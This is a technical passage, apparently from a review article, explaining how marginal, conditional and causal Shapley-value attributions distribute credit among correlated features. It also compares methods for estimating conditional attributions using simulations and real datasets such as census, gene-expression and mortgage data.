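This shows that a marginal attribution of zero is poor evidence that a model treats men and women alike, but not that conditional attributions detect discrimination. In the two-feature example, x1 receives 0.45 whether x2 is a stand-in chosen to hide x1 or a legitimate factor that happens to be correlated with it. The auditor in Sundararajan and Najmi's example and the auditor of the census model would see the same kind of number. To interpret it, they would need to know which features the model uses and whether it is fair to use them.

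A second argument is that conditional attributions measure how well each feature predicts the label when the classifier is as good as possible. The output f(x) of such a classifier equals the true probability of the label given x, so averaging f over the absent features, given the known ones, produces the true probability of the label given the known features alone. Frye and colleagues checked this with a random forest that used people's use of ten other drugs to predict whether they had taken LSD. They trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features and computed Shapley values from the accuracies. These values agreed with the conditional attributions of the original forest.

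When inputs are correlated, marginal attributions can be misleading even about which features help the model. Frye and colleagues measure a feature's global importance by averaging its attributions for the probability that the model assigns to the correct label, so a negative value suggests that the feature makes the model worse. In one of their simulations, which can be read as a medical example, severely ill patients are more likely to get intensive treatment and more likely to die, but among equally ill patients the treatment slightly lowers the death rate. The marginal value for treatment was negative because splicing gives too much weight to rare cases, such as mildly ill patients who had intensive treatment and died. The conditional value was positive. In another example, a neural network classified abalone, a type of shellfish, as young or old from their sex, four weights and three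 lengths. One feature had a large negative marginal value, but no feature had a negative conditional value.

### Choosing by purpose

To settle the dispute, Chen and colleagues propose choosing between marginal and conditional attributions based on what the user wants to know. Someone who wants to understand a particular model should use marginal attributions, which are "true to the model". Someone who is using the model only as a tool to learn about the world should use conditional attributions, which are "true to the data". They support this with three studies.

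One is the mortality study of 25,535 people from a US health survey, in which body mass index received credit without being in the model. Its marginal attribution was zero, which is correct if the question is what the model computes. Chen and colleagues suggest that conditional attribution could help reveal when a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature that its builders left out. They add that simpler tools, such as checking the correlations directly, can also find features that stand in for the missing one.

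In the second study, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by marginal and by conditional Shapley value, then followed each ranking to set up to ten features to their averages, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. The conditional ranking sometimes put features near the top that the model hardly used, and changing those had little effect on the prediction.

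This result is guaranteed because setting a feature to its average changes the log-odds of a logistic regression by β_j(x_j − mean of x_j), which is the marginal attribution. The study also changed each feature while keeping the others fixed, which an applicant can do on a form but often can't do in real life. Someone who takes a better-paid job may also borrow less and pay bills on time, and all of these changes will affect the output of the bank's model. Advice about what to do therefore requires knowing how the features affect one another, which neither kind of attribution includes. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a way to add this information.

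Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a simpler adjustment for loans. They compare the applicant with a single reference person instead of using averages. This person matches the applicant on everything the applicant can't change, such as age, so those features receive zero and the whole attribution goes to features the applicant could change, such as education.

In the third study, Chen and colleagues took the measured activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, chose 40 genes at random, and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the summed activity of those 40 plus noise. They trained a lasso to predict the response and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values, once using marginal values and once using conditional ones. Both rankings found more of the 40 causal genes than a random ranking would, and the conditional ranking found more than the marginal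 one at every position in the list. When several genes are correlated, a lasso tends to keep one and drop the others, and it may keep the wrong one. Conditional attributions give some credit to the genes it dropped.

However, the spreading can happen in the model instead of the explanation. Chen and colleagues repeated the study with an elastic net, which penalises both the absolute values of the coefficients, as the lasso does, and their squares. Suppose two features are identical and the model needs a total coefficient of 1. The absolute values add up to 1 however the model divides it. The squares add up to 1 if one feature has the whole coefficient, but only to ½ if each has half, so the elastic net divides it equally. Marginal attributions of the elastic net found more causal genes than marginal attributions of the lasso, and performed about as well as conditional attributions of the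 lasso. The estimates needed for the conditional attributions took six hours to compute on a laptop, while tuning and training the elastic net took seconds.

An elastic net can also reduce the disagreement between the two kinds of attribution. If the model in the two-feature example were ½·x1 + ½·x2, both kinds would give ½ and ½ for the record (1, 1). But only people who train the model themselves have this option. A regulator who has to explain a bank's existing model can't replace it.

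Conditional attributions are also "true to the data" only to the extent that f is, because they average the outputs of f. If the lasso drops a causal gene that is independent of all the genes it keeps, that gene's conditional attribution is zero. A gene with no effect of its own receives credit if it is correlated with one that has an effect, just as x1 received 0.45, so a gene that helps predict an outcome may not cause it. In the simulation, this misplaced credit did less harm than the lasso's omissions. But the simulated response was a plain sum of gene activities, and Chen and colleagues leave open which approach would work better for discovery with nonlinear models.

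### What someone who wants both can have

Some users have both purposes. A bank has to tell applicants what its model used, and it also has to find out whether the model disadvantages a protected group through correlated features. No single set of attributions can meet three reasonable demands at once:

- An unused feature receives zero.
- Models that agree on all real data receive the same attributions.
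- The attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.

To see why, suppose that x1 and x2 are always equal, and compare the model x1 with the model x2. Unused features must receive zero, so x2 gets zero in the first model and x1 gets zero in the second. The two models agree on all real data, so their attributions must match, and both features must get zero in both models. The attributions can then only add up to zero. This argument doesn't depend on Shapley values, so it applies to every attribution method. Marginal attributions violate the requirement that models with the same behaviour receive the same explanation, and conditional attributions violate the requirement that unused features receive zero.

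Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, propose a value function meant to respect both the model and the data. It replaces absent features with fixed baseline values and multiplies the model's output by the probability density of the resulting input, so that improbable inputs count for little. They show that this protects the attributions against changes to the model in regions with little data. Conditional attributions are not fully protected, because when the known values are rare, a few rare cases determine the conditional average. But the compromise weakens two of the demands. It guarantees zero attribution only for features that affect neither the model nor the density, so a correlated feature that the model doesn't use can still receive credit. The attributions also add up to a difference between density-weighted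 predictions, which is hard to explain to a loan applicant.

The simpler option is to report both kinds of attribution. In the two-feature example, the marginal attributions of 0 and 1 show that the model uses only x2, and the conditional attributions of 0.45 and 0.55 show that x1 carries much of the same information. If x1 is a protected trait, the bank then has reason to examine whether x2 is a legitimate factor. Reporting both also requires clear labels. Sarpong and Commey endorse Sundararajan and Najmi's recommendation that anyone who publishes Shapley values should name the value function.

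For global importance, there are more ways to separate unique from shared information. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) defines three measures of how much a feature improves the best possible prediction of an outcome: on its own, when added after all the other features, and on average over all orders of adding the features (its Shapley value). Suppose the outcome is x2 plus noise, and x1 again has a correlation of 0.9 with x2. The first three rows of this table show how much of the outcome's predictable variance (1 in total) each measure assigns to each feature.

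| Measure | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature on its own | 0.81 | 1 |
| Feature after the other is known | 0 | 0.19 |
| Shapley value | 0.405 | 0.595 |
| Proportional marginal effect | 0 | 1 |

The last row comes from *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022). With two features, this measure divides the total in proportion to what each feature adds after the other is known. Here those amounts are 0 and 0.19, so x2 receives everything. Like Shapley values, these effects are never negative and account for the whole variance, but they give nothing to an input outside the model, however strongly it is correlated with the others. *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2023) calls the credit that Shapley values give such inputs "Shapley's joke" and recommends computing both measures. Both divide variance, so they can't explain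 a single prediction.

People often want global importance so they can decide which features to keep, but Shapley values are a poor guide for this. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) gives an example in which features form a chain. X1 has a variance of 1, X2 is X1 plus noise, X3 is X2 plus noise, and the outcome is X3 plus noise, with each noise term also having a variance of 1. Once X3 is known, X1 and X2 add nothing to the prediction of the outcome. But Shapley values average over all the orders in which features can become known, including those where X1 or X2 comes before X3, so X1 gets 2/6 and X2 gets 5/6, compared with 11/6 for X3. A cutoff would have to be above 5/6 to exclude both redundant features, and the Shapley values don't show where to set it.

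MinShap replaces the average contribution over orders with the minimum. X1 and X2 each add nothing in at least one order, so they score 0, while X3 always adds at least 1. The method relies on the condition that if a feature adds nothing to some coalition, it adds nothing to any larger one, which Zheng and Raskutti call null monotonicity. They prove that under this condition, the minimum is zero exactly when the feature is redundant given all the others.

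In principle, one could test this directly by removing each feature and retraining the model. Zheng and Raskutti argue that combining many feature orders gives more stable results. They compared removing one feature at a time with MinShap, which combines many orders, on four simulated problems with 20 features and 3,000 records, repeating each simulation 100 times. MinShap selected features more accurately than removal, which kept too many irrelevant ones. In the problem closest to a linear model, the sets of features MinShap selected in different repetitions overlapped by 98 per cent on average, compared with 71 per cent for removal. Repeating removal on many random halves of the data closed most of the gap but took much longer.

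The condition fails when features matter only in combination. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent, each is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the outcome is x1·x2. Neither feature alone helps predict the outcome, but the two together determine it. Each has a minimum contribution of zero, so MinShap would discard both. It would also discard both of two identical features, and restricted permutation may do the same.

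## Can causal knowledge settle how correlated features share credit?

Two features can be correlated for several reasons, and you often can't tell from the data which one applies. Suppose a model uses the severity of a patient's obesity, x1, and of her sleep apnoea (interrupted breathing at night), x2, to predict how tired she will be during the day. As in the earlier two-feature example, both features average 0, their correlation is 0.9, and the model, f = x2, ignores x1. For a patient with x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, the marginal attributions are 0 for obesity and 1 for apnoea, and the conditional ones are 0.45 and 0.55.

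Obesity and apnoea could be correlated because obesity causes apnoea, apnoea causes obesity, a genetic predisposition causes both, or each makes the other worse. All four explanations can produce the same joint distribution, in which case no amount of data on the two features can distinguish them. But how the features should share credit depends on which explanation is right. If obesity causes apnoea, it is part of the reason for the patient's tiredness, whereas if a genetic predisposition causes both, losing weight would not help her.

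### Putting causes before effects

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) proposes averaging each feature's contribution only over orders that reveal known causes before their effects. The value function is still the conditional one, so in the example, knowing obesity alone is worth 0.9 and knowing apnoea alone is worth 1.

| Order | Obesity | Apnoea |
|---|---|---|
| Obesity first | 0.9 | 0.1 |
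| Apnoea first | 0 | 1 |
| Average of both | 0.45 | 0.55 |

If obesity causes apnoea, only the first row is used, and if apnoea causes obesity, only the second is used. If they have a common cause or affect each other, neither has to come first, so the result is the ordinary conditional attribution.

These values satisfy efficiency, linearity and the null player property, but not symmetry. If the correlation were 1, obesity and apnoea would carry the same information, and symmetry would require ½ for each. Putting obesity first instead gives it 1 and apnoea 0. Frye and colleagues consider this an advantage when one feature is known to determine the other.

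In their census data, they placed age, sex, race and native country before the other eight features, such as education and marital status. Sex had a relatively small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours, which the model uses.

Frye and colleagues also reverse the order to test for discrimination. They simulated college admissions in which women applied more often to the more competitive department. In one version of the data, this was the only reason fewer women got in. In the other, unrecorded referrals also favoured men. They trained a neural network on each version and used only orders that place department before gender. Gender received essentially no credit in the first version and some credit in the second. Ordinary Shapley values don't distinguish the two, because they generally give gender credit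 in both. But the test requires someone to decide that choice of department is a fair influence on admission, which is not a causal question.

Giving up symmetry also makes the values sensitive to causal arrows that hardly matter. *Causal Shapley Values* illustrates this with a model that returns 1 when exactly one of two independent binary features is 1. When the prediction is 1, each feature receives ¼. If the analyst declares that the first feature causes the second, but with zero strength, the data stay the same, yet the asymmetric values change to 0 for the first feature and ½ for the second.

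### Intervening on the patient instead of the program

*Causal Shapley Values* changes the value function instead of the orders:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

The do-operator, from Judea Pearl's theory of causal inference, represents setting the known features to their values, overriding whatever would normally determine them. The absent features change only if the known ones affect them. Setting obesity to 1 raises the expected apnoea to 0.9 if obesity causes apnoea, but leaves it at 0 if a genetic predisposition causes both. Observing an obesity of 1 raises it to 0.9 in either case.

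| Source of the correlation | Asymmetric values | Causal values |
|---|---|---|
| Obesity causes apnoea | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.45 and 0.55 |
| Apnoea causes obesity | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| A third factor causes both | 0.45 and 0.55 | 0 and 1 |
| Each affects the other | 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.45 and 0.55 |

Janzing and colleagues also used the do-operator, but they applied it to the model's inputs and arrived at marginal attributions. Changing the obesity score entered into the model does not affect the patient's apnoea. Causal Shapley values describe a change in the patient's actual obesity, which may also change her apnoea. Both are interventions, so the common label "interventional SHAP" is easy to misread, but it nearly always refers to changing the model's inputs.

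The third row of the table favours causal values, because asymmetric values give obesity 0.45 there even though changing a patient's obesity would not change the prediction. In the first row, the two methods disagree even though the causal structure is fully known. The causal values average over both orders, and obesity gets credit only when it comes first. *Causal Shapley Values* suggests that asymmetric values may suit events with a clear order in time, because people tend to blame the root cause. It also shows that one can combine the restricted orders with the do-operator, which gives 0.9 and 0.1 in the first row and 0 and 1 in the third.

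*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) objects that causal Shapley values give credit to features that only pass on information from their causes. If apnoea were an exact copy of obesity, each would have a causal Shapley value of ½, even though apnoea would add nothing of its own. So even someone who knows the causal graph still has to decide what kind of contribution to measure.

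The do-operator also lets us split an attribution into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect is the change in the prediction when a feature takes its actual value and the distribution of the absent features stays the same. The indirect effect comes from the change in that distribution when the feature is set to its actual value. In the first row, obesity's 0.45 is all indirect and apnoea's 0.55 is all direct. Marginal attributions contain only direct effects.

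*Causal Shapley Values* shows the difference with a model of bicycle rentals in Washington. On two days in 2012, one in October and one in December, the temperature was about 13 degrees and the model predicted about 6,200 rentals. That temperature is cool for October and warm for December, but the marginal attributions for temperature and season were nearly the same on both days, with most of the credit going to temperature. The causal values, which assumed that season affects the weather, gave credit to both features and differed between the days. Asymmetric values gave most of the credit to season.

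### What marginal and conditional attributions assume

The same framework clarifies the dispute over marginal and conditional attributions. *Causal Shapley Values* proves that causal values equal the marginal ones if hidden common causes produce all the dependence between features, and equal the conditional ones if mutual influence produces all of it. The third and fourth rows of the table are examples.

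Rozenfeld's objection that conditional attributions treat correlation as causation doesn't always hold. Fixing x1 and filling in x2 with likely values has the same effect as adding a causal arrow from x1 to x2, and fixing x2 adds the reverse arrow. Both arrows are real when obesity and apnoea worsen each other, so the mistake is assuming them for all correlated features. Marginal attributions require no causal assumptions about the world only as long as they are used to describe the program. Someone who reads them as the effects of changing a patient's features is assuming that no feature affects another.

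### Computing do-Shapley values exactly

Jung and colleagues introduced do-Shapley values in 2022. They use the same do-operator but require a full causal graph, which has an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025, *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*). In return, they can explain a real outcome Y as well as a model's output, using the value function v(S) = E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ]. For example, giving an employee a degree may raise her seniority, and through it her salary, but it can't change her age. With a conditional value function, the expected values of both age and seniority would change, and with a marginal one, neither would.

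The original method needed a separate formula for each coalition and models to estimate each formula's terms. Parafita and colleagues instead train one model of the whole causal system and use it to simulate any intervention. But the number of coalitions still doubles with each added feature.

*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation by grouping interventions that have the same effect. If obesity affects tiredness only through apnoea, then setting both has the same effect on tiredness as setting apnoea alone. The algorithm finds all the classes of equivalent coalitions and evaluates each class once, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of classes. In a chain of 20 features, where each affects only the next and the last affects the outcome, it evaluates 21 classes (one for each feature and one for the empty coalition)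 instead of about a million coalitions. If all 20 features affect the outcome directly, no two coalitions are equivalent, so grouping does not reduce the number of evaluations.

The computation therefore stays manageable for sparse graphs in which most features act through a few others. Witter and colleagues counted the classes in 156 real datasets and often found far fewer than the maximum, though they tested only datasets small enough to check by brute force. A predictive model that uses all its inputs is the worst case, because every input has its own arrow into the prediction. The method helps explain outcomes within a causal model, but not most black-box predictions.

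It also assumes that the graph has no cycles, which rules out the fourth row of the table, and that the data are enough to determine the effect of each intervention. Hidden common causes can prevent this. Witter and colleagues prove that if the data determine the effect of intervening on each feature alone, they also determine the effects of intervening on several at once. For the experiments, they learned the graphs from the data and treated them as correct, so the results show that the computation works but not that the attributions are right. They leave the effect of errors in the graph to future work.

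A causal graph can also make asymmetric Shapley values easier to compute. If one feature causes all the others and they are otherwise independent, computing ordinary conditional Shapley values is intractable even for trivial models. Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola (2026) prove in *Beyond Shapley* that asymmetric values can be computed efficiently in this case if the model is a decision tree.

### When the outcome causes a feature

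Do-Shapley values give zero to any feature that doesn't cause the outcome. This makes sense for someone deciding what to change, but not for a doctor making a diagnosis, because symptoms are effects of the disease. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives the example of a diabetes test on patients who have eaten breakfast. Blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. Breakfast is unrelated to having diabetes, but conditional Shapley values suggest that a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely.

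A good model will use breakfast to interpret the glucose level. A patient who ate 100 grams should have a level of about 125 if she doesn't have diabetes, so a reading of 130 is no cause for concern. If she ate only 20 grams, her level should be about 93 without diabetes and 133 with it, so the same reading points to diabetes. The negative attribution to breakfast correctly describes such a model but is misleading about the causes or signs of diabetes.

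Martin and Haufe propose observing the feature under study while intervening on the other known features. Intervening on glucose breaks its link with both breakfast and diabetes, so breakfast then provides no information about diabetes and gets zero attribution. Glucose keeps its positive attribution, whereas do-Shapley values would give zero to both.

### Separating genes from clinical variables

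In a study of colorectal cancer, the assumed causal order changed how important genes appeared. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (Van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 845 patients. A random forest used tumour stage, tumour location, age, gender and the activity of 500 genes to predict how long patients would survive without a relapse. Its C-index, roughly the share of patient pairs that a model ranks in the right order, was 0.754, where chance is 0.5. Retraining without the gene data lowered it only to 0.731.

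This small drop measures only what the genes add to the clinical variables, so it can understate the genes' importance if they influence the tumour stage. Van de Wiel and colleagues therefore treated the 500 genes as one feature and computed asymmetric values with that feature always before stage. Age, gender and location could come anywhere in the order.

The model's inputs also included two summaries of the genes. One was an established classification of tumours into four molecular subtypes. The other was a set of scores from a second random forest, which predicted tumour stage from the genes alone. The table shows how the model's improvement over chance, 0.254, is divided among the features.

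| Feature | Symmetric | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|
| All gene features | 0.130 | 0.173 |
| – the 500 genes | 0.076 | 0.082 |
| – molecular subtype | 0.028 | 0.043 |
| – stage predicted from genes | 0.025 | 0.048 |
| Tumour stage | 0.091 | 0.062 |
| Age, gender and location | 0.033 | 0.019 |

Most of the genes' gain went to the summaries, whose total rose from 0.053 to 0.091. Van de Wiel and colleagues explain that the forest restricts the 500 genes' influence more than the summaries'.

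The conditional value function also requires a way to fill in 500 absent genes. Van de Wiel and colleagues compressed the genes into ten components, which captured about half of their variation. They drew likely values of these components given the known features, then used the gene values of the real patient whose components were closest to those drawn. Doubling the number of components made no qualitative difference.

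The rise from 0.130 to 0.173 depends on the assumption that genes come before stage. Gene activity in a tumour may also change as the disease advances, in which case some of the credit should return to stage. Van de Wiel and colleagues warn against interpreting the values causally without further assumptions.

### When the causal graph is uncertain

The main objection to all these methods is that the causal graph is rarely known, so they replace one unsettled choice with another. An error in the graph can greatly change the result. In the example, reversing a single arrow raises obesity's asymmetric value from 0 to 0.9. Frye and colleagues warn that wrong causal information would cancel the benefits of their method, and advise users to have an expert verify that information. Kumar and colleagues, among other critics, see the need for causal information as a limitation. Rozenfeld replies that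 leaving it out only replaces explicit assumptions with implicit ones.

A more practical reply is that partial causal knowledge is enough. We can know that age comes before education, or that one second of a recording comes before the next, without a complete causal graph. Asymmetric Shapley values can use a single known relationship and treat the other features symmetrically. *shapr* (2025), a software package for R and Python, computes asymmetric and causal Shapley values from a partial causal ordering of the features.

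This reply works only for features whose causal order is known. Within each unordered group, the user of causal Shapley values must still say whether the correlations come from hidden common causes or from mutual influence, which amounts to choosing between marginal and conditional attributions for that group. Van de Wiel and colleagues decided against causal values because clinicians often don't know which it is, and the truth may be a mixture of both. Asymmetric Shapley values don't require this choice because they use conditional attributions within every group.

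Others try to learn the graph from the data. *Causal SHAP* (2025) uses an algorithm that tests which features are independent once others are known. With three or more features, these tests can determine the direction of some arrows but leave others undirected. If obesity and apnoea are the only two features, the tests can't distinguish obesity causing apnoea from apnoea causing obesity. An analyst who can't rule out any of the four explanations can still compute the attributions under each and report the range. For obesity, the causal values run from 0 to 0.45 and the asymmetric values from 0 to 0.9.

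## How well can conditional attributions be estimated from data?

The conditional attributions for obesity and sleep apnoea relied on knowing that a patient with an obesity score of 1 has an expected apnoea score of 0.9. With real data, an analyst has to estimate such values. Conditional Shapley values require the distribution of the absent features given the known ones for every coalition. Ten features have 1,022 coalitions besides the empty and the full one. Asymmetric Shapley values require the same estimates.

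An analyst could average the model's output over all records that share the known values, but when features are continuous, usually no other record matches even one of them exactly. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* compares 24 algorithms on how they remove features and, separately, on how they make the Shapley formula tractable. An algorithm that handles the formula well can still give wrong conditional attributions if it fills in the absent features badly.

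### Four ways to fill in the absent features

Aas and colleagues kept most of KernelSHAP and replaced only the step that draws absent features from the marginal distribution. They proposed four replacements.

The Gaussian method assumes that all the features are jointly normal, with a mean vector μ and a covariance matrix Σ estimated from the training data. If S is the set of known features and R the set of absent ones, the absent features given x_S are also jointly normal, with

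mean = μ_R + Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S)

covariance = Σ_RR − Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ Σ_SR

Here Σ_SS is the block of Σ for the known features, Σ_RR is the block for the absent ones, and Σ_RS and Σ_SR contain the covariances between the two sets. For a patient with an obesity score of 1, the formulas give apnoea a mean of 0.9 and a variance of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. The analyst draws many values from this distribution, runs the model on each, and averages the outputs.

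The Gaussian copula method converts the features to normal scores, as Borgonovo and colleagues did for restricted permutation, and then applies the Gaussian formulas. Each feature can have a distribution of any shape, but the dependence between features must still be Gaussian. The method therefore cannot represent, for example, two features that are only loosely related in ordinary cases but reach their extremes together.

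The third method makes no assumption about shape and relies on nearby observations. It weights each training record i by its distance from the case being explained, measured only on the known features:

D_i² = (x_S − x_S,i)ᵀ Σ_SS⁻¹ (x_S − x_S,i) / |S|

w_i = exp(−D_i² / 2σ²)

The method combines the known values with each record's values for the absent features, runs the model on each combination, and takes a weighted average of the outputs. σ determines how close a record must be to count. If σ is small, the average depends on a few very similar records and is noisy. If σ is large, dissimilar records also count, which weakens the dependence between features. As σ grows without limit, all the weights become equal and the method becomes standard KernelSHAP.

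Nearby observations become scarce as more features are known. Suppose there are 2,000 training records, and a record counts as near on a feature if it is among the closest tenth by that feature. If the features are independent, about 200 records are near on one known feature, 20 on two, 2 on three, and probably none on four. Correlation slows this decline but does not stop it. The analyst must then rely on a handful of records or include dissimilar ones.

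The fourth method therefore uses nearby observations only when at most three features are known, and the Gaussian or copula method for larger coalitions. The Gaussian formulas need only means and covariances, which all the records help to estimate. When most features are known, few are left to fill in, so a wrong assumption about their distribution may also do less harm. With 10 features, only 175 of the 1,022 coalitions have three or fewer members. Their influence is larger than their share of the coalitions, because the Shapley formula gives every coalition size the same total weight. Aas and colleagues chose the limit of three informally, after seeing how the methods performed in their experiments.

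### Simulations with 3 and 10 features

Measuring the error of an estimate requires the true conditional distribution, so Aas and colleagues simulated the data. With three features, they tested six set-ups, pairing each of two models with each of three feature distributions. The models were a linear regression and boosted trees fitted to step functions. The distributions were normal, skewed with heavy tails, and divided into two clusters. In each set-up, they drew 2,000 training records ten times and explained 100 new predictions each time.

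For the linear model with normal features, standard KernelSHAP was accurate when the features were independent, but every new method was more accurate once the correlation exceeded 0.05. Among the new methods, the Gaussian method was generally best for normal features, and the method based on nearby observations was generally best for clustered ones. The Gaussian and copula methods did well when the features were strongly skewed.

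With 10 features, the Gaussian method again did best on normal data. The harder test used skewed, heavy-tailed features and boosted trees. The table shows the mean absolute difference between the estimated and true conditional Shapley values.

| Method | Mean error |
|---|---|
| Standard KernelSHAP | 1.182 |
| TreeSHAP | 1.181 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.526 |
| Gaussian | 0.377 |
| Nearby observations | 0.307 |
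| Nearby observations, then copula | 0.236 |
| Nearby observations, then Gaussian | 0.199 |

The best combination reduced the error by about a third compared with nearby observations alone, and by almost half compared with the Gaussian method alone.

KernelSHAP estimates marginal attributions, but the test counts any difference from conditional attributions as an error, so KernelSHAP's large error does not show that it samples badly. Janzing and colleagues' experiment was instead biased toward marginal attributions, and neither test can settle which kind is better. The TreeSHAP result is stronger evidence of a flaw, because the version tested aims at conditional values and was supposed to account for some of the dependence. *shapr* also describes this version as often severely biased.

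### Mortgage data without known answers

Aas and colleagues then applied the best combination to real data from a bank. The 28 features summarised a year of each customer's account balances and transactions, using measures such as the average, maximum and variability. Boosted trees trained on 12,696 records predicted who would default on a mortgage.

The combined method and standard KernelSHAP gave similar attributions for two features that were almost independent of the rest. Their attributions were very different for the variability of the number of transactions and the maximum balance of the checking account, which both depended strongly on many other features. Aas and colleagues also clustered the features into 12 groups and added up the attributions in each. One group raised a customer's predicted risk the most according to the combined method, but lowered it the most according to KernelSHAP.

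So the choice of method can reverse an explanation that a bank might give a customer. Nobody can tell from the data which explanation is closer to the true conditional attributions, because the features' true distribution is unknown. Aas and colleagues trust the combined method because of their simulations, in which they chose the skewed 10-feature distribution to resemble these data. They did not test the method's accuracy with 28 features.

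### Regression and generative models

To estimate the conditional value function without filling in any features, an analyst can train a regression with the known features as inputs and the model's output as the target. This works because the conditional expectation has the smallest mean squared error of all predictions of f(x) that use only the known features. In the apnoea example, where f = x2, regressing f on obesity gives 0.9 × obesity, which is exactly v for that coalition. The original model makes predictions only for real records, so it never has to extrapolate.

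Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023) tested two versions of this idea in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*. One trains a separate regression for each coalition, and the other trains a single surrogate model for all of them. The surrogate takes as input the feature values, with absent ones set to zero, and indicators that mark which features are absent. Without the indicators, it could not distinguish an absent feature from one whose value is zero.

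Olsen and colleagues trained the surrogate on a copy of every record for each coalition. With 1,000 records, this produces 254,000 rows for 8 features and more than 65 million for 16. With a neural network, drawing coalitions at random during training, as Frye and colleagues had done, can remove the need to store these copies.

Generative models fill in the absent features by learning their distribution, without assuming that it is normal. One approach grows a decision tree for each coalition, which sorts records by the known features, and then draws the absent values from records in the same leaf. *Using Shapley Values and Variational Autoencoders to Explain Predictive Models* (2021) instead trains one set of neural networks for all coalitions. An encoder converts the known features into a probability distribution over a few hidden numbers, and a decoder converts each draw from it into plausible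 values for the absent features. During training, some features of each record are hidden and the networks learn to restore them, guided by an extra encoder that receives the whole record. The autoencoder can handle both categorical and numerical features, and can be trained on records with missing values.

### Which method works best when

Olsen and colleagues compared these methods on simulated data with eight normally distributed features, 1,000 training records and 250 predictions to explain. The correlation between neighbouring features was 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9, and the models ranged from linear regression to nonlinear models with interactions.

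Methods that assumed the correct distribution were the most accurate in most settings. Among the others, generative models usually did best at low to moderate correlations. Separate regressions improved as the correlation rose, and at 0.9 projection pursuit regression, which adds up smooth functions of weighted sums of the features, was often the best. The marginal method did well when the features were uncorrelated but was often the worst at 0.9.

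A regression also has to be flexible enough for the model it explains. For a plain linear model with correlated features, separate linear regressions were the most accurate method, but they did poorly when the model included products such as x1·x2. If only x1 is known and the correlation is ρ, the expected value of x1·x2 is ρ·x1², which a straight line cannot fit. When Olsen and colleagues explained a random forest, boosted-tree regressions did slightly better than projection pursuit.

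The ranking hardly changed with 100 or 5,000 training records, except that the marginal method did relatively better with 100. It changed more when the features were skewed and heavy-tailed. The Gaussian method lost its advantage, and the variational autoencoder generally came second to a method that assumed the correct skewed distribution.

The methods also differ greatly in speed. For one model with interactions, the Gaussian method needed 37 minutes of processor time to explain the 250 predictions, or about nine seconds each, mainly because it ran the model almost 16 million times. Projection pursuit took less than two minutes to train and then explained all 250 in about half a second. The two neural surrogates took about 7.5 and 14 hours to train. A bank that has to explain every decision immediately could accept a long training time, but not the Gaussian method's nine seconds per applicant.

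### Choosing a method for real data

Without known answers, an analyst can still rank methods by how well their estimated value functions predict the model's output. The score is the average of

[ f(x) − v̂(S) ]²

over many cases and coalitions, where v̂(S) is the estimate. Its expected value is the mean squared error of v̂(S) plus a term that depends only on how much of f(x) the known features leave undetermined. This second term is unknown, but it is the same for every method, so a lower score indicates a better estimate of the value function.

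Olsen and colleagues used this score on four real datasets, one of them in two versions.

| Data and number of features | Model explained | Best method | Best score | Marginal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone without sex, 7 | Projection pursuit | Projection pursuit and a neural surrogate | 1.169 | 8.679 |
| Abalone, 8 | Projection pursuit | Variational autoencoder | 1.180 | 9.144 |
| Diabetes, 10 | Regression on principal components | Linear, additive and projection pursuit regressions | 0.126 | 0.196 |
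| Red wine, 11 | Random forest | Random forests | 0.071 | 0.145 |
| Census income, 14 | Boosted trees | Boosted trees | 0.026 | 0.041 |

Apart from the neural surrogate, all the regressions listed as best methods train a separate model for each coalition. These separate regressions were best or tied for best in four of the five rows, usually when they used the same type of model as the one being explained. The Gaussian method came close only on the diabetes data, where most features look roughly normal.

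A conditional method can also do worse than a marginal one, which ignores the correlations. On the census data, where lower scores are better, the marginal method scored 0.041, linear regressions scored 0.043, and a neural surrogate of the kind Frye and colleagues had used scored 0.085, about twice the marginal score. Olsen and colleagues had not tuned that network for these data, and memory limits meant they could evaluate the methods on only 162 people. With so few people, the autoencoder's 0.027 is practically equal to the best method's 0.026. The autoencoder took five and a half days of processor time, while the best method, which trained 16,382 separate sets of boosted trees, took 35 days.

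The lowest possible score is unknown, so even the method with the best score may be far from correct. And the score measures errors in v rather than in the Shapley values, and errors in v can partly cancel or add up in the Shapley formula. In Olsen and colleagues' simulations, methods with low scores usually had accurate Shapley values. But in one simulation in *Using Shapley Values and Variational Autoencoders to Explain Predictive Models*, with 10 features and 1,000 records, the Gaussian method scored slightly better than the autoencoder, although its Shapley values had a larger average error (0.038 compared with 0.029).

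The *shapr* software computes this score automatically, and its developers recommend trying several methods. It includes most of the methods described here and lets users choose a different one for each coalition size, which generalises Aas and colleagues' combination. Several researchers worked on the software, the original estimators and the comparisons, so they were often judging their own methods.

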